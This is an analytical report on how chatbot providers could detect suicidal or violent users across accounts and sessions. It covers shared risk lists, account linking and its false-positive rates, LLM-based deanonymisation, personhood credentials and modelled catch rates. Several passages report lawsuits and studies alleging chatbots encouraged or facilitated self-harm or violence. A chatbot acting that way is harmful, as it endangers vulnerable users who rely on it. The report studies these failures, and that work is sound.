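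Registers seem to help many of the people who use them. Three in four of the Gamstop users surveyed no longer gambled online, and 48% no longer gambled at all (Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*). In Australia, 81% of surveyed users of the BetStop register had completely stopped betting on sports or racing (ACMA's *Self-excluded gamblers reporting a better quality of life*, 2025). However, only 3% of the people invited to the Australian survey took part (SBC News, 2025), and those who were doing well may have been more willing to reply.

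The *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) explains that some people get past the self-exclusion register because the details they gave it don't match those on their betting account. It found that the extent of this was unclear. Chatbot companies would face the same difficulty, and they often know less about their users than betting companies do.

Registers can also fail to protect the people who need them most. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that Swedish patients who gambled despite excluding themselves were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions. They mostly used sites that Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, didn't cover. For chatbots, the equivalents would be small foreign services and models run on a person's own computer.

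### Should companies share a list of people at risk?

People choose to join a gambling self-exclusion register, but companies would add people to a shared list of suicidal or potentially violent chatbot users, perhaps without telling them. Other companies would then learn something very personal about users who had never confided in them, and some people might stop talking honestly to any chatbot if they knew about the list.

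The list would also spread one company's mistakes to every other company. If a company listed everyone who asked the three questions in the earlier example, it would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of them.

The consultancy BSR found similar problems when it examined Lantern in 2023, even though Lantern is aimed at offenders. In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, BSR warns of risks to privacy, freedom of expression and equal treatment. It points out that if several companies close someone's accounts because of one unsubstantiated signal, that person has to appeal to each separately. Some members also told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to check them. A suicidal remark could be even harder to judge out of context, because it might be a joke, a song lyric or part of a novel.

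A company that receives a signal could respond gently, by giving only a more careful answer and the number of a helpline. A mistaken signal would then do much less harm than if it led to a closed account, but another company would still have learned that someone might be suicidal. Companies could reduce this harm by sharing no conversation text and deleting each signal after a few weeks, though a hacker who obtained the list before then could still expose everyone on it.

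A better reply is to let people choose whether to share information across chatbots. Someone who has had several episodes of depression might want every chatbot they use to know what helps them in a crisis and whom to contact. Gamstop, a gambling self-exclusion scheme, has more than 600,000 registered users, so many people will ask companies to protect them from a danger they recognise. But people who don't see a crisis coming won't sign up, and they may be reluctant to involve anyone else. Only about one in ten active BetStop users had named a support person, according to Eccles, although those who did were more likely to exclude themselves for life (70% compared with 56%).

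On this evidence, a voluntary scheme is worth trying for suicide and self-harm, while a compulsory list would expose many people for an uncertain benefit. The case for sharing without consent is stronger when someone threatens other people, because the potential victims have no say in the user's choice. Companies could limit such signals to cases that trained staff had reviewed and judged credible and imminent. This limit would prevent many mistakes, but it would have excluded Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025.

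## Linking accounts to one person, and the errors this makes

Even without warnings from other companies, a provider can try to recognise people who return to its own service by linking accounts or sessions, which means inferring that they belong to the same person. A correct link lets the provider enforce a ban or connect warning signs that were split between two accounts. If the provider links two different people by mistake, one of them may lose their account or get strangely cautious replies because of what the other wrote.

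### What a provider can compare

A provider can look for matches in several kinds of information, but two different people can match on any of them.

| Information | Examples | Why two people might match |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, phone number, date of birth | Relatives share phone numbers, and strangers share names and birthdates |
| Payment | Card, billing address | One person may pay for a whole family |
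| Device and network | Browser, computer, internet connection | Households, offices and libraries share them |
| Writing and topics | Spelling habits, hobbies, health problems | People with similar lives write about similar things |

Two accounts can belong to the same person even when no match is found between them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses and phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that each belongs to a different person.

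In its April 2026 post, OpenAI doesn't explain which information it compares to find a banned user's other accounts and block new ones, or how often it makes mistakes.

### Recognising people from what they write

Language models have made it much easier to link accounts from their text alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took thousands of Reddit users and split each person's comments into an earlier and a later profile, with a one-year gap between them. For each earlier profile, the software had to pick the matching later one from 10,000 candidates or decline to guess. This resembles linking an abandoned account to a new one.

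When the researchers set the software to be right in 99% of its guesses, it found about a third of the matches. In its best result across all their experiments, it found 68% of matches with 90% of its guesses right. An older method that didn't use language models found almost none at that level of accuracy.

The software identified far fewer people when it had less information about them. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. With 90% of its guesses right, the software found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A chatbot provider may therefore have little chance of recognising someone from their first few messages, but a much better chance after months of conversation.

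A larger pool of candidates also makes matching harder. When the researchers linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, the software found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, again with 90% of its guesses right. They estimate that the share found would fall to about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, but did not test pools that large.

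In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which its AI model asked scientists about their work. They tried to identify 33 of the scientists by searching the web, and named 11. They judged nine of these names to be right but had no way to confirm them. Scientists who describe their published research are easier to find than most chatbot users, but the experiment shows that people can reveal who they are to a chatbot without giving their name.

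Accuracy also depends on which people the software has to tell apart. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a person's posts after seeing 20 examples. Accuracy varied by about 17 percentage points depending on whether the other posts came from random users, people writing about similar topics, or people connected to the author. A provider that tested its system on random pairs of users could misjudge how well it separates two people in the same support group. A person's writing also changes across settings and over time, and some people now write with help from AI. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for these changes.

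### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new accounts belongs to a banned user, and that a detector flags 80% of these accounts and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 new accounts, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 that belong to banned users and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 that don't, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is:

**share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)**

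Here, b is the share of new accounts that belong to banned users, c is the share of those accounts the detector finds, and f is the share of other accounts it wrongly flags. In this example, b is so small that even a low f produces more false flags than true ones.

As with the Wikipedia software, a stricter setting reduces false flags but misses more returning users. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector in this example could produce any of these results for 100,000 new accounts:

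| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Returning users found | Returning users missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,995 (5%) | 94 | 6 | 2% |
| 999 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 7% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 53 | 47 | 35% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 29 | 71 | 74% |

The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only prompts a staff member to review the account, a provider might accept 999 false flags to find 80 people who had been banned for threatening violence. If a flag closes the account automatically, even the strictest setting in the table would cause one innocent person to lose their account for every three returning users it caught.

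Human review can remove many of the errors. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags in the 1% row and clear 95% of the false ones. They would confirm the flags on 72 returning users and about 50 innocent people, so 59% of the remaining links would be right. To do this, they might have to read the private conversations of almost 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Lermen and colleagues use a similar formula, with an extra term for people who have a matching account but whom the software links to the wrong one. A chatbot provider making this error would recognise that a banned user had returned but judge them by a different banned user's history.

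They also estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their software could find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its guesses right. This estimate is uncertain because, to be that accurate, the software could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who had no match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such people. It seems to have made no false matches among them at that setting, but this would be unsurprising even if it wrongly matched as many as 1 in 1,700, in which case fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right.

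### The bans of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber complained on Reddit that OpenAI had closed their account over an alleged link to another account it had closed earlier. The user denied ever having another account and said that OpenAI rejected their appeal about an hour later, according to ITHome.

Other users complained about sudden bans around the same time, though not necessarily for the same reason. One, who claimed to have paid for ChatGPT for about four years, said OpenAI had automatically rejected two appeals, one within minutes and the other in about a minute (iXBT's *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*). Another suspected that the ban was caused by a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another location. Minfin's *Владельцы платных подписок ChatGPT теряют доступ к аккаунтам* (2026) reports that OpenAI's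 support staff directed that user to the appeals process without giving a reason for the ban, and that a mass ban had not been confirmed.

These are users' claims, and OpenAI has not explained the bans or said how many people they affected. The Reddit user may have been falsely linked to a banned account, may share a device with someone whose account OpenAI had closed, or may not be telling the truth. Any large system for linking accounts will make some false links, so a few complaints can't show whether OpenAI's system is unusually bad. The share of these bans that OpenAI reverses on appeal would be more informative, but only if someone examines each appeal properly.

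A false link can do serious harm. Some of the banned users said they had lost notes and diaries kept in ChatGPT. A person in distress who loses their account this way may also lose a record of warning signs that could have helped ChatGPT respond.

One mistake can also affect many people when a provider treats their accounts as a group. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and later restored them. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, called the suspension a false positive (NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*). In its message to Belo, Anthropic had said that its staff reviewed the automated findings before acting. If Molina is right, that review didn't catch the mistake.

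### Age prediction and identity checks

OpenAI already uses people's behaviour to estimate their age. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics they discuss. When the company is unsure, it applies the protections for teenagers.

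Age prediction doesn't link accounts. It may not distinguish between two 15-year-olds who do their homework at the same time, and it has less history to use when a teenager opens a new account. But OpenAI's way of handling age-prediction mistakes would also suit uncertain links between accounts. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager keeps their account, gets an email and can correct the mistake, so the harm from a wrong guess is small and temporary.

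To prove their age, ChatGPT users may need to take a live selfie, upload an official identity document, or both, depending on the country. Persona, an outside company, checks the images and deletes them within seven days. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI receives only the person's date of birth or an estimate of their age, not the images.

This protects privacy but makes the check little help in finding out whether one person has two accounts. If the ages of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were spread evenly over 60 years, about 32,000 would share each date of birth. To recognise a returning user, OpenAI or Persona would have to keep something unique to that person, such as a coded version of a document number.

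### Proving one person per account without a name

Adler and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, propose a way to limit the number of accounts per person without identifying anyone. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. It would work like this:

1. Someone proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are a real person who has not already received a credential from it.
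2. The issuer gives them a credential, which they store on their own device.
3. When they sign up for a service, they use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold a valid credential that nobody has used there before. The service does not see the credential itself or learn their name.
4. If the service bans them, it can refuse further accounts to the holder of that credential.

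The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and two services can't tell that they share a customer, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer. This scheme resembles the certified pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick suggested in 2001, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single organisation controls who can use the internet. A person could then hold one credential from each issuer. If a chatbot provider accepted five issuers, a banned user could return up to four times.

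Credentials could help providers detect distress over time as well as enforce bans. A provider could let someone link a new account to the credential behind their old one, then transfer their safety summaries without learning who they are. This would not work across companies, because the credentials are designed to prevent different services from linking their users.

According to Adler and colleagues, the main risks include the theft or sale of credentials and the exclusion of people who can't get one or struggle with the technology. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to balance security, usability and trust, describes two blockchain systems that already try to verify that each participant is a unique person. Idena gives participants a kind of Turing test, and Humanode scans their faces.

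### Whether people disclose less when someone might act on it

A stronger link between conversations is of little use if it makes people stop writing about what troubles them. Anestis and Green (2015), in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality On Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, asked 789 members of the US National Guard about current suicidal thoughts in two sets of questions. The participants knew that their answers to one set could lead to a referral, and 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts on that set, compared with 9.4% on the other.

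Of those who disclosed suicidal thoughts on the more confidential questions, 61.5% (about 45 people) denied them on the questions that could lead to a referral. But 39% of those who disclosed on those questions (about 18 people) denied such thoughts on the more confidential ones. Some of the inconsistency must therefore have had causes other than fear of a referral, possibly including the order of the questions, which the researchers did not vary. Overall, about a third fewer people disclosed suicidal thoughts when a referral was possible.

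Soldiers returning from deployment were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems on an anonymous test as on the Army's standard one, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* found that anonymity increased reports of post-traumatic stress among British military personnel, but not reports of common mental disorders.

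The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial, *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) sent 324 American veterans a survey with one of three levels of privacy. More privacy did not consistently lead to more disclosure. Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and were highest at the middle level. The researchers suggest that privacy may affect who answers a survey more than how honestly they answer. But the groups were small, and the sensitive subjects the researchers list don't include suicidal thoughts.

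*Non-disclosing youth* reports that 25.9% of young people who explained why they had not told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts were worried it wouldn't stay confidential. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults said they feared that professionals would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalised against their will. One student held back because they didn't know the reporting laws in the state where they were studying.

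People may also reveal only part of the danger they are in. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of suicidal thoughts during pregnancy and after birth, told her therapist that she had the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. A chatbot user who did the same could seem much safer than they were.

This evidence comes mostly from surveys and healthcare, and people may react differently to a chatbot. An opinion article in Transformer, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argues that people speak more openly to chatbots partly because the companies rarely contact the police. If so, people's openness may depend more on what a provider does with a disclosure than on whether it knows their name.

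If an identity check makes people less willing to disclose that they are at risk, even a moderate drop in disclosure could cancel out the benefit of better linking. Suppose 1,000 people at risk would all disclose it if they felt anonymous, and the provider could link the conversations of 70% of them. It would see the full pattern for 700 people. If an identity check raised the linked share to 95% but reduced disclosure by a third, the provider would see the full pattern for only about 630. In this example, the check would help only if disclosure fell by less than about 26%.

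### Data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies collect personal data only for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as they need it. Someone who gives a phone number to secure their account may not expect the company to use it to link two sets of conversations. The company also has to justify keeping enough information to recognise a banned person later, especially if that person asks it to delete their data.

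The regulation gives extra protection to health information, which could include a note that someone is suicidal. If a provider attached that note to the wrong person's account, it would be storing false health information about them. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and a provider would find it hard to defend using an unreviewed link to close an account that someone relied on for work.

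OpenAI gives users an email address for objections to age prediction, and it stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified their age. A fair system for linking accounts would need something similar. It would also have to tell users when it has linked their account to another, so that they can object.

### Which approach is best?

The argument for stronger identity checks is that they are more reliable than guessing which accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker when she returned after her ban, and a credential tied to her first account might have stopped her at sign-up. It could also have cleared the Reddit user who denied having another account. But everyone would have to complete the check to stop a small number of people. If 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users couldn't or wouldn't do so, 7 million people would lose access,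 including some with nobody else to talk to.

Supporters of anonymous access can reply that a chatbot can't respond to a danger nobody tells it about. Someone who is afraid of being reported can still get a careful answer and a helpline number in a logged-out session. Anonymous users also don't have to start from nothing each time. For *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention programme in the US Air Force, researchers had participants create a code from their answers to personal questions. Codes like these can link one person's anonymous surveys over time, with match rates as high as 92.7%. A chatbot could offer logged-out users a similar code, which they could choose to use to restore their safety context. This wouldn't stop someone planning violence from leaving their history behind.

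A provider could instead link accounts only after a serious violation. It would keep identifying information only for a short list of people whom reviewers had judged dangerous. A short list also reduces false matches. If any two people have a 1 in 10 million chance of being falsely matched, comparing a newcomer with 1,000 banned users gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false link. With a million banned users, the chance is almost 1 in 10.

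The provider would still have to check every newcomer against the list, so this approach is less private than it first appears. Cryptography may eventually help. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a service ban or penalise anonymous users for violations it discovers later.

For threats of violence, linking accounts after a serious violation seems the best of the three options, provided that a person reviews each link before the company closes an account. It would not help most people in despair, because they have broken no rule. Letting them choose to connect their own accounts would help them more, and it would avoid false links because the user confirms each one.

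## How much a memory-based warning system can catch

OpenAI has not published a catch rate for its safety summaries, but we can estimate how much logged-out use, new accounts and provider switching might reduce it. The estimate below starts with one person and extends to everyone at risk. Its inputs are assumptions except where a measurement is cited.

### Logging in only some of the time

Suppose that a person at risk has six conversations that each contain a warning sign, and that the system raises an alarm once four of them are in the same record. The person is logged in each time with probability p, independently of the other times, and logged-out conversations never reach the record. The chance of an alarm is the chance that at least four of the six conversations are logged in:

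**P(alarm) = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶**

The three terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six logged-in conversations. The alarm is certain at p = 1, and its probability is 0.90 at p = 0.8 and 0.34 at p = 0.5. Being logged out one time in five lowers the chance of an alarm by only about a tenth, but being logged out half the time lowers it by about two-thirds.

The system could make up for some of this by requiring fewer warning signs, but it would then flag more safe people. The last column of this table assumes that a safe person also has six conversations, all logged in, and that each conversation has a 10% chance of looking like a warning sign.

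| Signs needed for an alarm | Caught at p = 0.8 | Caught at p = 0.5 | Safe people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 66% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 90% | 34% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 66% | 11% | 0.006% |

Lowering the requirement from four signs to three nearly doubles the catch rate for people who are logged out half the time, but it also flags about 12 times as many safe people.

Some evidence supports waiting for several signs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that risk factors tended to appear together and to recur from one reply to the next. It treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm. The study looked at chatbots' messages, not users'. If users' warning signs cluster in the same way, the provider may learn little more from ten worrying messages in one bad evening than from two, which is a reason to count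 conversations instead of messages.

The number of warning signs matters as much as how often the person logs in. With twelve telling conversations instead of six, someone who is logged in half the time has a 93% chance of setting off the four-sign alarm. Some people produce far more text than twelve conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their relatives. That is an average of about 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a system that assessed each one separately would often have had little text to assess.

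Explicit statements were rare even in these logs. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing violent thoughts. The true numbers may be higher because the researchers checked only messages their software had flagged on a strict setting. But a system that counted only explicit statements could still have too few to detect risk, even for someone who wrote to a chatbot all day.

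A time limit on the record can have the same effect as a reset. If a person shows one sign of risk a month and the provider deletes its notes after two months, the record never holds more than three signs. An alarm that requires four signs then never goes off, even if the person is always logged in.

### One change of account

Suppose the person is always logged in but switches to a new account once, after s of the six conversations that each contain a sign of risk. The provider then has two records, one with s signs and one with 6 − s.

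| Signs before the change | Signs after it | Alarm at four signs | Alarm at five signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | At the fifth conversation | At the sixth conversation |
| 2 | 4 | At the sixth conversation | Never |
| 3 | 3 | Never | Never |
| 4 | 2 | At the fourth conversation | Never |
| 5 | 1 | At the fourth conversation | At the fifth conversation |

If the five possible splits are equally likely, a system whose alarm needs four signs catches the person 80% of the time, missing them only when the signs divide evenly. If the alarm needs five signs, the system misses three of the five splits and catches the person 40% of the time.

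Changing accounts can also delay the alarm. If a person kept the same account, the four-sign alarm would sound at the fourth conversation, but a change after the first or second sign delays it to the fifth or sixth. A person whose crisis comes after the fourth conversation but before the delayed alarm would still be counted among the 80% caught, even though the alarm came too late to help.

If the provider has a probability r of linking the two accounts before it matters, the catch rate becomes:

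**catch rate = 1 − (1 − r) × share of splits missed**

With r = 0.5, it rises from 80% to 90% for the four-sign alarm and from 40% to 70% for the five-sign alarm, so linking helps more when the alarm requires more signs. The formula doesn't account for false links, which could add another person's warning signs to the record and set off an alarm.

### Why a ban is worse than an ordinary change of account

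An ordinary change of account can come at any point, and one of the two records often still contains enough signs of risk to set off an alarm. A ban, however, comes just after an alarm, when the provider knows most about the person. If the person returns unnoticed, their new record contains none of that history. In the example, they have only two more conversations that show signs of risk, and another alarm would require four.

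If the account had stayed open, the chatbot would have had the earlier context for the fifth and sixth conversations. After a ban, it has that context only with probability r. r is likely to be lower for a banned person than for someone who has forgotten a password, because the banned person has a reason to avoid being recognised. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's detection system missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker when she returned.

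### From one person to everyone at risk

Some people at risk say so plainly in a single conversation, and the provider doesn't need memory to notice them. The overall catch rate has to include these people:

**overall catch rate = b + (1 − b) × M × R**

Here, b is the share of people at risk whom single-conversation screening catches. M is the share of the rest whom the system would catch with a complete record of their conversations. R is the part of M that remains after identity resets.

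| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.3 | Assumed, with a partial measurement discussed below |
| M | 0.6 | Assumed |
| People who never reset | 70%, all of M survives | Assumed |
| People logged in half the time | 20%, 0.34 of M survives | Share assumed, 0.34 calculated above |
| People whose telling conversations are never connected | 10%, none of M survives | Assumed |

These shares give R = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.77. Resets reduce the overall catch rate to 0.62, from 0.72 with complete records.

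Among 1,000 people at risk, single-conversation screening catches 300 and adding memory catches another 323. The system misses 97 people because of resets and 280 whom it would have missed even with a complete record. On these assumptions, resets cause about a quarter of the misses, and the rest occur because the system doesn't detect danger in conversations it can already connect.

That affects where a provider should put its effort. Preventing every reset would raise the catch rate from 0.62 to 0.72. Raising either b from 0.3 to 0.5 or M from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.73. Linking conversations for half of the people whose conversations are never connected would add only about two percentage points, but could still be worthwhile if those people include someone planning an attack.

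The result depends heavily on the assumed shares, as the next table shows.

| Never reset | Logged in half the time | Never connected | R | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The catch rate never falls below 0.30 because single-conversation screening also works in new accounts and logged-out sessions. But it can't catch people who move to a service that doesn't screen conversations. If the 10% in the main example ran a model on their own computers, none of them would be caught, and the overall rate would fall from 0.62 to 0.59.

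### How well single-conversation screening works

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement relevant to b. It examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI.

Ash has two safeguards, the model's own reply and a separate classifier that looks for suicide and self-harm risk. The researchers used another language model to search the conversations for possible risk. It flagged 800, of which the classifier had detected 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found risk in 80. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught only about 85% of the known cases.

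Ash still offered crisis resources in its own replies in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed. Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing how the software had classified them. They found risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but six cases are too few to establish a precise rate.

Despite these results, b could be below 85%. Stamatis and colleagues measured how often Ash recognised risk in conversations that contained it, while b is a share of people at risk, including those who never say anything alarming in any single conversation. If 35% of people at risk (a guess) say so plainly at least once and screening catches 85% of them, b is about 30%. People who choose a mental health chatbot may also be more open about suicidal thoughts than people who ask a general chatbot for help with a will.

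Violence may be harder to screen for than suicide. When Moore and colleagues checked the messages their software had flagged, they agreed with 85% of the flags for suicidal thoughts but only 62% of those for violent thoughts.

A chatbot can also notice a sign of risk and still respond badly. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tended to fail on them, so neither percentage shows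 how often the models respond well in ordinary use.

No comparable measurement exists for M, because OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries don't measure what share of real people the system would catch.

### If the people at highest risk reset most

A warning system can have a fairly high overall catch rate and still miss many of the people in the greatest danger. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people at risk are in much greater danger than the others. Of these 100, only 30 never reset, 30 are logged in half the time, and the provider never connects the conversations of the other 40. Across all 1,000 people, the shares of these three groups are still 70%, 20% and 10%.

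The overall catch rate is still 0.62, but it is 0.47 for the 100 people at highest risk and 0.64 for everyone else. If those 100 people account for half of the deaths and attacks that follow, the system will have flagged the person beforehand in only about 55% of cases.

It is unclear whether people in the greatest danger reset more often. A ban gives a violent user a reason to start again, and someone close to suicide may badly want privacy. But some people become too attached to a chatbot to leave it. Moore and colleagues describe participants who devised rituals and coded messages to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot between sessions. Such people seem unlikely to abandon an account by choice.

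People in greater danger may also write more openly about it. If single-conversation screening caught 50% of the 100 people at highest risk instead of 30%, their overall catch rate would return to 62%, even with all the resets.

### What documented cases show

Data from lawsuits and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 could in principle replace the assumed shares with real ones. This would require knowing whether the warning signs in each case were in one account, in several accounts, or with several providers, and that information is often missing.

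One of the better documented cases involves stalking in California. According to a court filing quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), OpenAI's systems flagged a man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and the company banned it. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised to him. His former girlfriend later reported him as her stalker. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports her allegation that the company ignored three warnings in all.

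If the filing is accurate, OpenAI had the warning signs but failed to respond to them adequately. The woman also asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the man from opening new accounts, which the company could do only if it recognised him.

The case also shows how easily someone can misread a warning sign. The filing cites a conversation title about suffocating fetuses. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, thinks the title probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy rather than a violent plan, though he calls this guesswork.

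The dispute over the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, is again about the response. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, a law firm's page for potential clients, claims that the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted the authorities. OpenAI has said ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Other lawsuits reveal less about accounts. *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm*, by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in these cases, describes Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student. His family alleges that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and became increasingly dependent on it. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, 2026) reports allegations that Jonathan Gavalas told Gemini about his doubts over ending his life, so at least some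 of the danger seems to have been explicit. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* covers a claim by James Gates of North Carolina. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

| Case | Chatbot | Accounts with warning signs | Had the provider noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge attack | ChatGPT | Two | Yes for the first, unclear for the second |
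| Stalking in California | ChatGPT | At least one | Yes, according to the lawsuit |
| Adam Raine | ChatGPT | Unclear | Its software had, according to the law firm |
| Zane Shamblin | ChatGPT | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Gemini | Unclear | Unclear |
| James Gates | ChatGPT | Unclear | It banned the user, but the timing is unclear |

Only the Tumbler Ridge case has a confirmed second account, and none of the six cases is known to have involved warning signs with several providers. In three of the six, the provider or its software had reportedly noticed something before the harm occurred, so a longer memory would not have fixed the first failure. The model's catch rate measures only whether the system raises an alarm. If a provider acts effectively on only half of its alarms, a system that catches 62% of people at risk protects at most 31% of them.

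Six cases can't provide the shares the model needs, and they are not a random selection. A case is more likely to become known if it involves an account that someone can find. Relatives may find a chat history on a phone and take it to a lawyer, while a logged-out conversation may leave them nothing to find. They may also stop looking after finding one account.

This bias could be large. Suppose that 60 of 100 serious cases involve one account and 40 involve scattered conversations, and that the public learns of half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public would then know of 30 cases with one account and 4 with scattered conversations. Scattered use would appear to make up about 12% of cases, when its true share was 40%.

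A larger collection of reports has the same weakness. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm submitted to a support group. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of them, Character.AI in 8.1% and Gemini in 4.3%. The researchers could not verify the reports and warn against using them to estimate how common such harm is.

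Their figures are weak evidence that other people see only part of someone's chatbot use. Among those reporting harm to themselves, 58% named ChatGPT and 14% named Character.AI, compared with 79% and 2% among relatives, partners and friends. Relatives may not know about a companion app, but the people reporting their own experiences were also younger, which could explain the difference.

Relatives and friends could select several chatbots on their form, but the published figures count each chatbot separately. Morrin and colleagues could use the original answers to count how many people reportedly used more than one. That count would be a minimum, but it would be better evidence than the lawsuits about the use of multiple chatbots.

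The known cases are also a very small and uneven sample. After removing duplicates and composite stories, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted one individual case of chatbot-related suicide from 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm from 2025. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), a lawyer estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about chatbot harms since May 2024. Her cases involve ChatGPT and Character.AI, but more recent complaints concern smaller platforms. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in under two years, although Gates survived.

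### How many people the percentages could represent

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The table applies them to 700 million weekly users, the figure for July 2025, and to 900 million, the figure Morrin and colleagues cite from a February 2026 OpenAI post.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | If 700 million | If 900 million |
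|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of signs. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve. Each figure covers a single week. More people would show such signs over a year, but fewer than 52 times as many, because some would appear in several weeks.

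If the people in the first row were the whole population at risk of suicide, resets would cause the system in the main example to miss about 100,000 to 130,000 of them. This estimate is rough because some people who write about suicidal plans are not in immediate danger, and some people who are in danger never write anything explicit.

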